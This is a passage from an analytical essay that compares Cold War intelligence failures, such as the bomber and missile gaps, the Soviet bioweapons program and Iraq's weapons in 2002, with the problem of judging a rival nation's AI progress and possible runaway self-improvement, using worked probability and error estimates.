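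Some disagreement comes from definitions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Informed people have also misjudged the near future. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

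### Judging the speedup from outside

A foreign government would mostly see the models a company releases. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump in capability, followed by progress at the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration became much stronger once METR added unreleased models.

Released models are also hard to measure precisely. Epoch AI could place the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 only within an 11-point range on its index, where the best American score had been rising by about 13 points a year before it sped up. Suppose a rival had been improving at that older American pace, and an observer compared two of its models released a year apart, each placed within an 11-point range. The observer would measure a gain of roughly 5 to 20 points if the pace had stayed the same, or roughly 18 to 33 if it had doubled. The observer could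 usually tell these apart, but only after a year, and on Cotra's extrapolation the warning might then come too late.

Even then, the scores would not show why progress had sped up. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four public measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three, but linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. An outside analyst could therefore detect a real speedup at a rival and wrongly conclude that AI was doing the rival's research.

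The analyst would also have no reliable domestic comparison, since METR studied only one American company and could publish little of what it learned. An estimate that a rival's research was accelerating might deserve moderate confidence. An estimate that the process was about to run away, or was far from doing so, would deserve low confidence, because it depends on whether r is above 1, and published growth figures are consistent with values from 0.8 to 2.1.

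## What the failures share and where they differ

The table compares the errors in the four historical cases. Its figure for Soviet heavy bombers, at most 150 in service plus 50 tankers, comes from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

| | Atomic test, 1949 | Bomber gap | Missile gap | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Missed warning | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
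| Size of the error | Test came almost 4 years before the most probable date | 700 to 800 bombers forecast, at most 150 in service | 140 to 200 launchers forecast for mid-1961, 4 in place | 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent estimated, only pre-1991 remnants found |
| Strongest evidence for the estimate | Prewar surveys showing little rich uranium ore | Bombers over Moscow and the size of their factory | Successful test flights | Iraq's record of making and hiding weapons |
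| Strongest evidence against it | Soviet orders for very pure calcium | Tail numbers on the bombers | No launch sites found outside the test range | Tubes that fitted a known rocket, and inspections that found nothing |
| Main false assumption | The Soviets were short of uranium | The Soviets wanted enough bombers to destroy American targets | The Soviets would build many of their first missile | Iraq would not obstruct inspectors unless it had weapons |
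| Organizational interest | None obvious | Air Force budget | Air Force budget | The CIA had committed itself on the tubes, and the White House was arguing for war |
| What ended the error | Radioactive dust | Spy-plane photographs and a fleet that did not grow | Satellite photographs and a Soviet agent | Invasion and a search of the country |

The missile forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, and the bomber forecast was about five times too high. Attachés could at least photograph bombers, but analysts had almost no direct evidence about launchers to hold their estimate down.

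In each false alarm, somebody stood to gain from a high estimate. No agency stood to gain from predicting that the Soviet atomic bomb would come late, so large errors can happen without a motive. The evidence against each estimate also looks stronger in hindsight. A few tail numbers, for example, seem more decisive to a reader who already knows how few bombers the Soviets built.

### Assumptions that analysts stopped testing

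In each case analysts lacked the fact they most needed, such as how much uranium the Soviets were mining or how many missiles they had ordered. The analysts had to make assumptions, most of which were sensible at first. They went wrong later, when they began to judge new evidence by whether it fitted those assumptions.

James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School worked with Robert Jervis on a study of the Iraq estimate. Wirtz says in Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs* that analysts stopped taking contrary evidence seriously once they read Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as proof of weapons. "No one stepped back and said, 'we can't disconfirm this anymore,'" he says.

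In a less famous error, American agencies put the Soviet armed forces at between 4 and 4.5 million people throughout the 1950s. According to Garthoff, the real number rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952 and 1953, then fell back to around 4 million. The estimate was therefore much too low at first and somewhat too high by the end of the decade.

In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had 3,624,000 people under arms, about 700,000 fewer than the American estimate. CIA director Allen Dulles ordered a new study, and his staff asked the military services to justify their numbers in detail, which in many cases they couldn't. By May the agencies had agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct." He was truthful about his troops but bluffing about his missiles, so analysts could not have settled either question by deciding whether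 to trust him.

### What an empty search is worth

When analysts look for a secret program and find nothing, they can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability, to calculate how much to lower their suspicion. The amount depends on how likely the search was to find a program if one existed.

Suppose analysts start with a 30 percent suspicion that a rival has a hidden program. Their collection is poor, so if the program exists there is a 70 percent chance that they will see nothing. If it doesn't exist, the chance of seeing nothing is 95 percent, because misleading signs occasionally turn up anyway. After they look and see nothing, the probability of a program is:

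(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24

Of 1,000 such suspicions, 300 would involve a real program, and analysts would find no evidence in 210 of those cases. In the other 700 there would be no program, and analysts would find no evidence in 665. A real program would therefore exist in 210 of the 875 cases where analysts found no evidence, or 24 percent.

Now suppose their collection is good and would miss a real program only 10 percent of the time. They would overlook 30 of the 300 real programs, so an empty search would cut the probability that a program exists to about 4 percent. The next table adds an even weaker search and a group of analysts who start 90 percent sure.

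| Chance of missing a real program | Probability after an empty search, starting at 30% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 49% |
| 70% | 24% | 87% |
| 90% | 29% | 90% |

Analysts who start out 90 percent sure that a rival has a secret weapons program, and who have poor collection, are right to change their minds very little when searches find nothing. But they should not become more certain, as some did about Iraq when they took failed searches as a sign of skillful hiding. They should also ask what their initial confidence was based on, since almost all of their final confidence depends on it.

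Repeating a search helps only if the new attempt could find what the last one missed. Ten satellite passes over a drug factory reveal little more than one if the weapons work happens indoors. Similarly, repeated readings of a rival's electricity use would add little if runaway AI self-improvement needed no extra chips.

### From one error to its opposite

In a memorandum a year after the first Soviet test, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States. Garthoff notes that the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. That November, in their first National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet intentions, the agencies warned of a "grave danger of war" that would peak around 1952.

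The missed test was only part of the reason officials were alarmed. North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 and China's entry into the war that autumn had also surprised the CIA. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* recounts that officials then moved the expected date of a Soviet attack much closer. The Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, put it only eight months away, and he and others talked of striking first with nuclear weapons.

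Sputnik had a similar effect on the missile estimates. Before the launch, the agencies' estimate of when the first Soviet ICBMs would be operational had been about right. The surprise led them to replace it with a date that was too early.

The bomber gap is an exception to the pattern of overcorrection, because the agencies followed it with another false alarm, the missile gap. They had not yet fully recognized the first mistake when they made the second, so they were not in a position to overcorrect for it.

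The agencies had certainly noticed the missile gap by the end of 1961, and over the next several years they forecast too few Soviet missiles. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued this in a series of *Foreign Policy* articles in 1974 and 1975, against the common view that American agencies habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat. The figures that Garthoff later compiled from the estimates support Wohlstetter's argument.

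| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, which had made the highest forecasts during the missile gap, expected no more than 900 Soviet launchers by 1970. The timing suggests overcorrection for the missile gap, but Garthoff blames the assumption that Soviet leaders would build only enough missiles to deter an attack. He finds that assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000 missiles.

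These low forecasts contributed to a new alarm. By the mid-1970s critics thought the agencies were too complacent, and in 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let an outside panel called Team B write a competing estimate. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had only 235 that year. Team B also described a relentless military buildup, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending.

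False alarms can also discredit people who later turn out to be right. Israeli commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts, reports in a note that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility when the May alarm proved wrong, so in October he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who were playing down the danger.

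Correcting for the last error is reasonable if its cause still applies. In 1991 the agencies were surprised by what Iraq had hidden, and they learned to allow for hidden weapons. But Iraq gave up its weapons that year, so the habit made the 2002 estimate worse.

### Tests, purchases and plans

American analysts knew so much about the hardware in the Soviet and Iraqi programs that they became overconfident about the plans behind it. Radar could track a Soviet missile from launch to impact, and laboratories could measure an aluminum tube to a fraction of a millimeter, but these measurements couldn't show how many missiles Khrushchev would order or what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

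The missile forecasts of the 1960s show the difference clearly, because by then the agencies could count missiles by satellite. Their figures for the current year and the near future were mostly accurate. Their forecasts five or ten years ahead were far too low, because satellite photographs could show silos under construction but not plans for silos that had yet to be ordered.

The same difficulty arises when an army masses near a border. American agencies tracked the Soviet buildups before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and others around Poland in 1980 and 1981 that did not lead to an invasion. Garthoff writes that in each case the agencies could not tell whether Soviet leaders would send the troops in.

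Watching a program's purchases does not guarantee an accurate estimate, even though a buyer presumably has a use in mind. Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates of nuclear programs during the Cold War, reports in Good Authority that assessments were typically less accurate for programs that imported a lot, even though outsiders should be able to track international trade. American and British intelligence had watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass adds that even a country's leaders may not know whether they want a weapon, or how soon they want it.

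Hardly anything except reactor fuel could explain the Soviet order for calcium from Germany, whereas Iraq's tubes had a good use in rockets. A purchase is therefore strong evidence of a plan only when other uses for the goods are unlikely. AI chips have many other uses, so a large order shows that a company could train a powerful model, but not that it is trying to automate AI research.

### Failures chosen in hindsight

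Garthoff lists other errors from the 1950s that, unlike the bomber and missile gaps, never became public issues. The agencies overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine force and expected the Soviets to build aircraft carriers. They also underestimated Soviet military spending and, in the mid-1950s, the supply of uranium.

At almost the same time as the bomber and missile gaps, American analysts made some less publicized errors in the opposite direction. They expected the Soviet force of medium jet bombers to level off at about 700 in 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In 1960 they predicted 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviets eventually built 709. These weapons threatened Europe and Asia rather than the United States. American agencies were overestimating one part of the Soviet arsenal and underestimating another, so a history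 of the bomber and missile gaps alone would wrongly suggest that they exaggerated everything Soviet.

A single bad outcome is also weak evidence of how well someone reasoned. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a long record of such predictions could show which. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* treats the wartime fear of a Nazi atomic bomb as mistaken, because Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942. It still considers the American scientists right to have pressed for a bomb that year, given how little they knew about Germany.

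To find out why estimates fail, researchers also need to study ones that succeeded. The historian Vince Houghton compares a success and a failure from the 1940s. As Jackson summarizes his argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, American intelligence did well against the German bomb program because General Leslie Groves controlled the whole effort, and did badly against the Soviet one because nobody had that authority. But central control would not necessarily have produced a better estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves expected them to need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement. The scattered agencies' estimate of 1953 was much closer.

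### The Soviet biological weapons program

The biggest missed warning of the later Cold War concerned biological weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their program at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty banning such weapons. The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. At least seven or eight were standby plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to.

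About 65,000 people worked in the Soviet bioweapons program, according to *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025). Western satellites were of limited use because a germ weapons plant looks much like an ordinary laboratory or drug factory from outside. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also made medicines for people and animals. Most scientists knew only their own part of the work, and those at the second of four levels of secrecy were told the program was purely defensive.

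After an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they did not know how large its biological weapons program was. The National Security Archive recounts that Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's leading institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and began to describe it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says the program's full size emerged only with that defection and another in 1992.

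The error was smaller in one respect than it looks from the numbers. The weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the main targets would have been in Europe and China. The stockpile also still consisted of older strains with no genetic modifications.

In terms of the earlier calculation, American collection would have missed most of this program no matter how often analysts looked, so finding nothing should hardly have changed their minds. AI research may be closer to this case than to the missile gap. Its data centers are easy to see, but civilian companies do the work, and the same buildings and equipment also serve harmless purposes.

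Soviet intelligence searched for an American biological weapons program that did not exist, and apparently found nothing in about twenty years. After the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that secret work was continuing. Leitenberg calls this deception "incomprehensibly foolish", though he concludes that it did not cause the Soviet violation.

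### Scoring many estimates at once

Researchers have tried to avoid relying on famous cases by scoring whole sets of nuclear estimates. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have sought nuclear weapons. They found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. They attributed this mainly to policy, with smaller contributions from culture, organizations and institutions.

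Bollfrass found almost the reverse. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass regards Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount studied only states that had probably tried to build a bomb, which are the hard cases. A broader set may include many easy ones. If 5 countries in 100 have weapons programs, an analyst who always answers "no program" will be right 95 percent of the time and miss every program. Analysts can therefore be highly accurate overall and still often be wrong about the countries that matter most.

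That doesn't explain why the studies disagree about the direction of the errors. They may disagree partly because they define errors differently, since analysts can predict a bomb too early and still underestimate the size of the program behind it. Forecasts can also be wrong about how many countries will get the bomb. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* finds that most of these forecasts were too pessimistic, and that independent experts erred this way more than intelligence agencies did.

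*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 percent of those Miller could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies had learned from their early failures.

This result is more hopeful than the swings in Soviet missile forecasts during the same decade. One possible reason is that analysts judging nuclear intentions had many countries to learn from, while those forecasting Soviet missiles had only one rival to study and waited years to find out whether each forecast was right. A government judging runaway AI self-improvement would have even less to learn from, because it has never seen a case.

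American agencies could at least measure their accuracy on easier questions. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* reports that they did not systematically check how often their estimates were right, and argues that they could do so without changing how analysts work.

### Whether failure is inevitable

Betts doubts that reforms can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, people are torn between readings of it, and the reforms that follow each failure weaken over time. Most remedies also create new problems. For example, an agency that always reports the worst case will miss fewer threats, but its readers may stop taking its warnings seriously.

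Betts's notes include a story about a retired British official who had served in the Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His record was excellent, but his two mistakes were the world wars. Average accuracy of 90 percent is similarly little comfort if the other 10 percent includes the one event a government most needs to predict.

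Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, also quotes Betts as writing that decision makers commit most of the crucial mistakes, analysts some, and collectors few. That fits surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor better than the four weapons cases, in which the analysts' own estimates were wrong and would have misled a leader who believed them.

His claim that some failure is unavoidable holds up better, since the agencies erred in both directions, whether or not they had an organizational motive, and sometimes just after correcting an earlier mistake. If so, governments need arrangements that still work when the estimate is wrong. The Air Force had such an arrangement in 1949, when its filters detected the Soviet test even though it came almost four years earlier than the forecasters expected.

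## Assuming the rival thinks and builds as we do

In the late 1940s, American analysts filled gaps in their knowledge of the Soviet atomic program with details of the American one. Analysts judging Chinese AI have far more evidence but could make the same mistake. If they assume that China wants what OpenAI and Anthropic want, they may read an ordinary industrial policy as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. They may also overlook progress by another route if they assume that China needs the same chips and methods as American companies.

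In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a common argument in the AI industry: America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson has often heard people use it to defend American strategy just after admitting they are not China experts.

### What Beijing wants

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals and schools, and are not aiming for AGI. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 fits that description. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the plan calls for AI to reach 70 percent "deep integration" with six key areas by 2027, and mentions neither the United States nor competition.

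Some earlier official Chinese talk of AGI was less ambitious than it sounded. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, cites a 2023 call by the Communist Party's Politburo to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the party's newspaper explained it in the second sense, as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry also made it a funding priority, alongside the metaverse, for projects with data centers of just 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Translating the phrase as AGI could therefore have raised a false alarm.

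By 2026, the more modest translation could have caused readers to miss a warning. In the Five-Year Plan adopted that March, China's government said it would explore ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan treats this separately from general-purpose models, so the phrase probably means AGI here. A professor who works on AGI had also briefed the Politburo in April 2025, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. But the government said only that it would explore AGI, and left it out of the plan's executive summary.

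*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington research institute, considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. It judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

According to American Affairs, three views are current in China, and the central government has not yet settled on one approach. The last column of the table adds what an outside government might look for in each case.

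| Chinese view | Expected path | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language models will lead to AGI | More chips, data and training | Large clusters of advanced chips |
| AGI needs experience of the physical world | Robots and vehicles that learn by acting | Robot production and training centers |
| AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity | Many engineers find uses for it, and AGI is remote | AI in factories, offices and public services |

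Even a single company's approach to AI can be hard to classify. American Affairs cites the head of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as a believer in larger language models, while Qian quotes its chief executive describing a system that learns through "hands and feet".

If Beijing hasn't decided whether to race to AGI, there is no decision for better spying to discover. The Wire China reports no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project for AGI. This is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because American companies reached the frontier without such a project, and several Chinese companies have named AGI as their goal. On this evidence, an analyst could say with moderate confidence that Beijing was not directing a national race to AGI by the summer of 2026, but could not rule out a race among Chinese companies.

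### Self-improvement by another route

In the United States, people who expect runaway AI self-improvement usually picture software writing better software. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect machines to need physical experience as well. In their version, a model learns to predict how the world will respond to an action, then acts through a robot and uses the result to improve itself. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that existing data can't sustain this because it contains only what people have already expressed.

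Qian thinks this view comes partly from China's circumstances. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, but the country is very good at making robots, so a theory of AGI that depends on robots is attractive. Americans have plenty of chips and less manufacturing, and tend to favor a theory that depends on computing power. Neither side's preference is much evidence about which route will work.

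An American agency watching only for giant data centers could miss progress in robotics. But the Chinese process would also be slower, since robots have to move physical objects, so a late warning might do less harm than it would with software.

Chinese companies may also follow the American route without describing it in American terms. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its AI had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian notes that neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term.

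An analyst searching Chinese documents for that term would have missed both examples. Neither example proves that research was speeding up much, though. The number of new designs does not show how many were better than existing ones, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of progress. The difference in vocabulary was also shrinking by November, when Chinese lab leaders were openly discussing self-improving AI.

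### How Chinese analysts may misread American companies

American executives talk about superintelligence constantly, but Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often meets Chinese officials, doesn't take them very seriously. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di compares the American hope for superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality. Di thinks that the breakthrough may never come, and that the dream mostly consoles American companies that are losing ground to Chinese ones. Di expects the investment bubble to burst by 2030.

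Di could be right about the bubble and wrong about the technology, since investors can overpay for companies that are making fast progress. Di mentions firms that found programmers less efficient with AI. About a year later, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress a good deal. A government that had dismissed all talk of fast AI progress as salesmanship might have ignored METR's finding.

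Other readers may see more purpose in American policy than there is. An article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong publication, presents executive orders by successive presidents as steps in a national strategy for leadership in AGI, including Donald Trump's 2019 order, which was about AI in general. Advice to the government can also be mistaken for policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. A Chinese analyst used to the weight a party body's advice carries in Beijing might assume the program was already under way.

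Chinese officials can also worry about American AI without believing in superintelligence. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model against China.

### Chip controls and uranium controls

In the late 1940s American analysts trusted export controls and a shortage of ore to hold back the Soviet bomb. Some Americans now have similar faith in controls on AI chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful". It says Chinese companies have come close to American ones only because they have talent, use loopholes and copy American models through distillation.

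This explanation may be largely correct, but it makes the belief that controls work hard to disprove, because every strong Chinese model can count as a case of smuggling or copying. Anyone who holds that belief should say in advance what would change their mind. One example would be a Chinese model that clearly led every American model on a new set of hidden tests, since a company can't get ahead merely by copying.

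Chan agrees that smuggling and distillation have helped Chinese companies, but says distillation can improve a model only so far. Chinese researchers have also found ways to save computing power, such as building models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text and storing the numbers inside a model less precisely. American companies use such methods too, but Chinese companies have put more effort into them because they have fewer chips.

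Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening controls. Most independent estimates from 2026 are higher. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the controls failed, since the gap might have closed completely without them. Chan thinks controls slow China in the near term but encourage it to build its own chip industry, which may help it later.

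The comparison with uranium is weak because chips are much easier to count than ore was. A few companies make most of them, and outsiders can follow factories, sales and imports. Chan reports that Chinese chips had nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest model in 2026. American analysts in 1948 had no comparable information about Soviet mines.

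Computing power also limits AI more than uranium limited the first Soviet bomb. A bomb needs a certain amount of material, and the Soviet Union had found enough. An AI developer can nearly always use more chips to train larger models and run more experiments. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after visits to Chinese companies that summer, described computing power as a "real constraint" with "real workarounds". Confidence in chip controls is therefore better founded than confidence in uranium controls was.

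A national count of chips does not show what any one company can do with them. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several very large clusters. But the chips were scattered among small data centers, many of them underused. If one company had quietly gathered a tenth of them in one place, the national total would have been the same.

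### How far an estimate from chips could miss

Suppose analysts want to judge a Chinese company's progress on an unreleased model. They estimate how much computing power the company has and how efficiently its software uses it, then multiply the two to get its effective computing power. Suppose each estimate could be off by a factor of three. If both are off by that much in the same direction, the company's effective computing power is either nine times what the analysts think or a ninth of it.

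To turn this into months, the analysts need to know how fast effective computing power grows. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A common estimate for software efficiency is threefold. Four times three is twelvefold growth a year, so a ninefold error is worth:

12 months × log 9 / log 12 = 10.6 months

The next table shows the same calculation for other growth rates. The second and third rows use the lowest and highest estimates of software growth from the studies Cunningham and colleagues collected. The last row is for a hypothetical rival that is short of chips and can only double its computing power each year.

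| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Combined growth | Possible error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 10.6 months |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 11.5 months |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 40-fold | 7.1 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 14.7 months |

When growth is slower, the same uncertainty corresponds to a longer period, so chip controls could make a rival's progress harder to date even as they slowed it.

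Most of these errors are larger than the estimated gap between the two countries. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the American lead at six to nine months, while most independent estimates are between four and eight. If the analysts estimate that the Chinese company is seven months behind, an error of 10.6 months means it could be almost four months ahead or nearly 18 months behind.

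If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely to both be at their worst in the same direction. Suppose the analysts are 90 percent sure of each factor-of-three range. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90 percent range is a factor of about 4.7 rather than nine. At twelvefold growth, that is about seven and a half months either way, which is still about as large as the gap.

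But the errors may not be independent. An analyst who thinks little of Chinese engineers, or has great faith in export controls, may underestimate both the company's chips and its skill in using them. The two mistakes would then add up, as they did in 1949, when analysts underestimated Soviet ore and some Americans also looked down on Soviet science.

### Races against programs that did not exist

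Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2022 that the United States had twice raced against an opponent that was not racing. The first case was the German atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, so physicists who had fled Hitler feared he would get the bomb first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash program. It expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

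In the second case, the missile gap, American experts thought they were working desperately to catch up. Belfield argues that the main result in both cases was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner, perhaps ten years sooner for the bomb and five for the missile build-up. Nobody can check those figures, since they depend on what the United States would have done without the fear.

Belfield worries that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China, and wants them to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting toward AGI before they support an American sprint. That sprint could be expensive. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, and Belfield put the same share of 2022 GDP at about $84 billion.

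The German example is less clear-cut than the missile gap. President Roosevelt approved the American program in October 1941, eight months before the German decision, so there was not yet a German refusal to discover. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The mistake was to keep believing in the race afterward. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had no bomb program to deter, and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason. People who have committed themselves to a race may not stop even when they learn they have no opponent.

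Belfield's argument is based on two false alarms, but the Soviet atomic program was real. If American officials had demanded high confidence before taking it seriously, they could have taken reassurance from the ore figures until the day of the test. Belfield acknowledges that governments have also underestimated their rivals, but the argument gives them little help in recognizing the next real program.

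The Manhattan Project, begun to win what proved to be an illusory race with Germany, also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets. An American crash program to beat an imagined Chinese one could likewise help create a real one, by persuading Beijing that AGI was worth a national effort or by giving its spies more to steal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller makes the related point that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are right.

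## Planning for the worst case when the feared loss is total

Some American advisers on national security think the first country to build AGI could gain a permanent advantage over its rivals. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". RAND's Jim Mitre warned senators that AGI might bring the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (Washington Times, 2025). If a missed warning could mean permanent defeat, even a tiny chance that a rival is close to runaway AI self-improvement may seem to justify drastic action. Even if analysts then estimated that chance carefully and honestly, officials would still act as if the worst case were true.

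*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND's crisis exercises, how seriously participants took destabilizing options depended on how strongly they believed in a lasting first-mover advantage. The newsletter Import AI concludes from another RAND paper, Burdette and Demelash's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that telling leaders how powerful AI could become may make war more likely. The paper adds that uncertainty could also restrain leaders, who may not want to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't determine.

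### A threshold of one percent

Suppose officials must either act against a suspected program or wait. In the simplest version, the right choice costs nothing. Acting against a program that doesn't exist costs C, the cost of a false alarm. Waiting while a real program succeeds costs L, the cost of a missed warning. If p is the probability that the threat is real, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting costs p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

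p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If acting on a false alarm and failing to act on a real threat are equally bad, officials should act when the threat is more likely than not. But if acting on a false alarm does 10 units of harm and failing to act on a real threat does 990, the threshold falls to 10/1,000, or 1 percent.

Suppose analysts think there is a 0.5 percent chance that a rival is close to runaway self-improvement. Then they intercept a message that is three times as likely to turn up if the threat is real, say 60 percent of the time rather than 20 percent. Out of 10,000 such suspicions, 50 would be correct and 9,950 would be wrong. Analysts would intercept a message like this in 30 of the real cases and 1,990 of the others. The message therefore raises the probability to 30 in 2,020, or about 1.5 percent.

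That probability is above the threshold, so officials should act, even though the threat is absent more than 98 times in 100. Acting in all 2,020 cases would lead to losses of 19,900 from false alarms, while waiting would lead to losses of 29,700 from missed warnings.

Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly reasoned similarly after the September 11 attacks. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

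Analysts are badly equipped to work near such a low threshold. In the official American vocabulary, "almost no chance" means anything from 1 to 5 percent. An analyst who used those words would mean to reassure, but an official with a threshold of 1 percent would have to treat them as a reason to act. No one can show that they can tell a 0.5 percent chance from a 2 percent one when the event has never happened, because testing that skill would require a record of hundreds of similar forecasts.

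Small allowances for safety also compound. Suppose a rival is dangerous only if it is trying to automate AI research, has the means to do so, and will succeed within a year. An analyst who gives each condition a 15 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 0.3 percent overall. A more cautious colleague who gives each one 30 percent gets 2.7 percent. Both could defend every step, but only the second estimate is above the threshold.

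If officials regard the loss as infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. Instead of asking how likely the threat was, they would ask only whether analysts could rule it out, which analysts can almost never do.

### When acting could start a nuclear war

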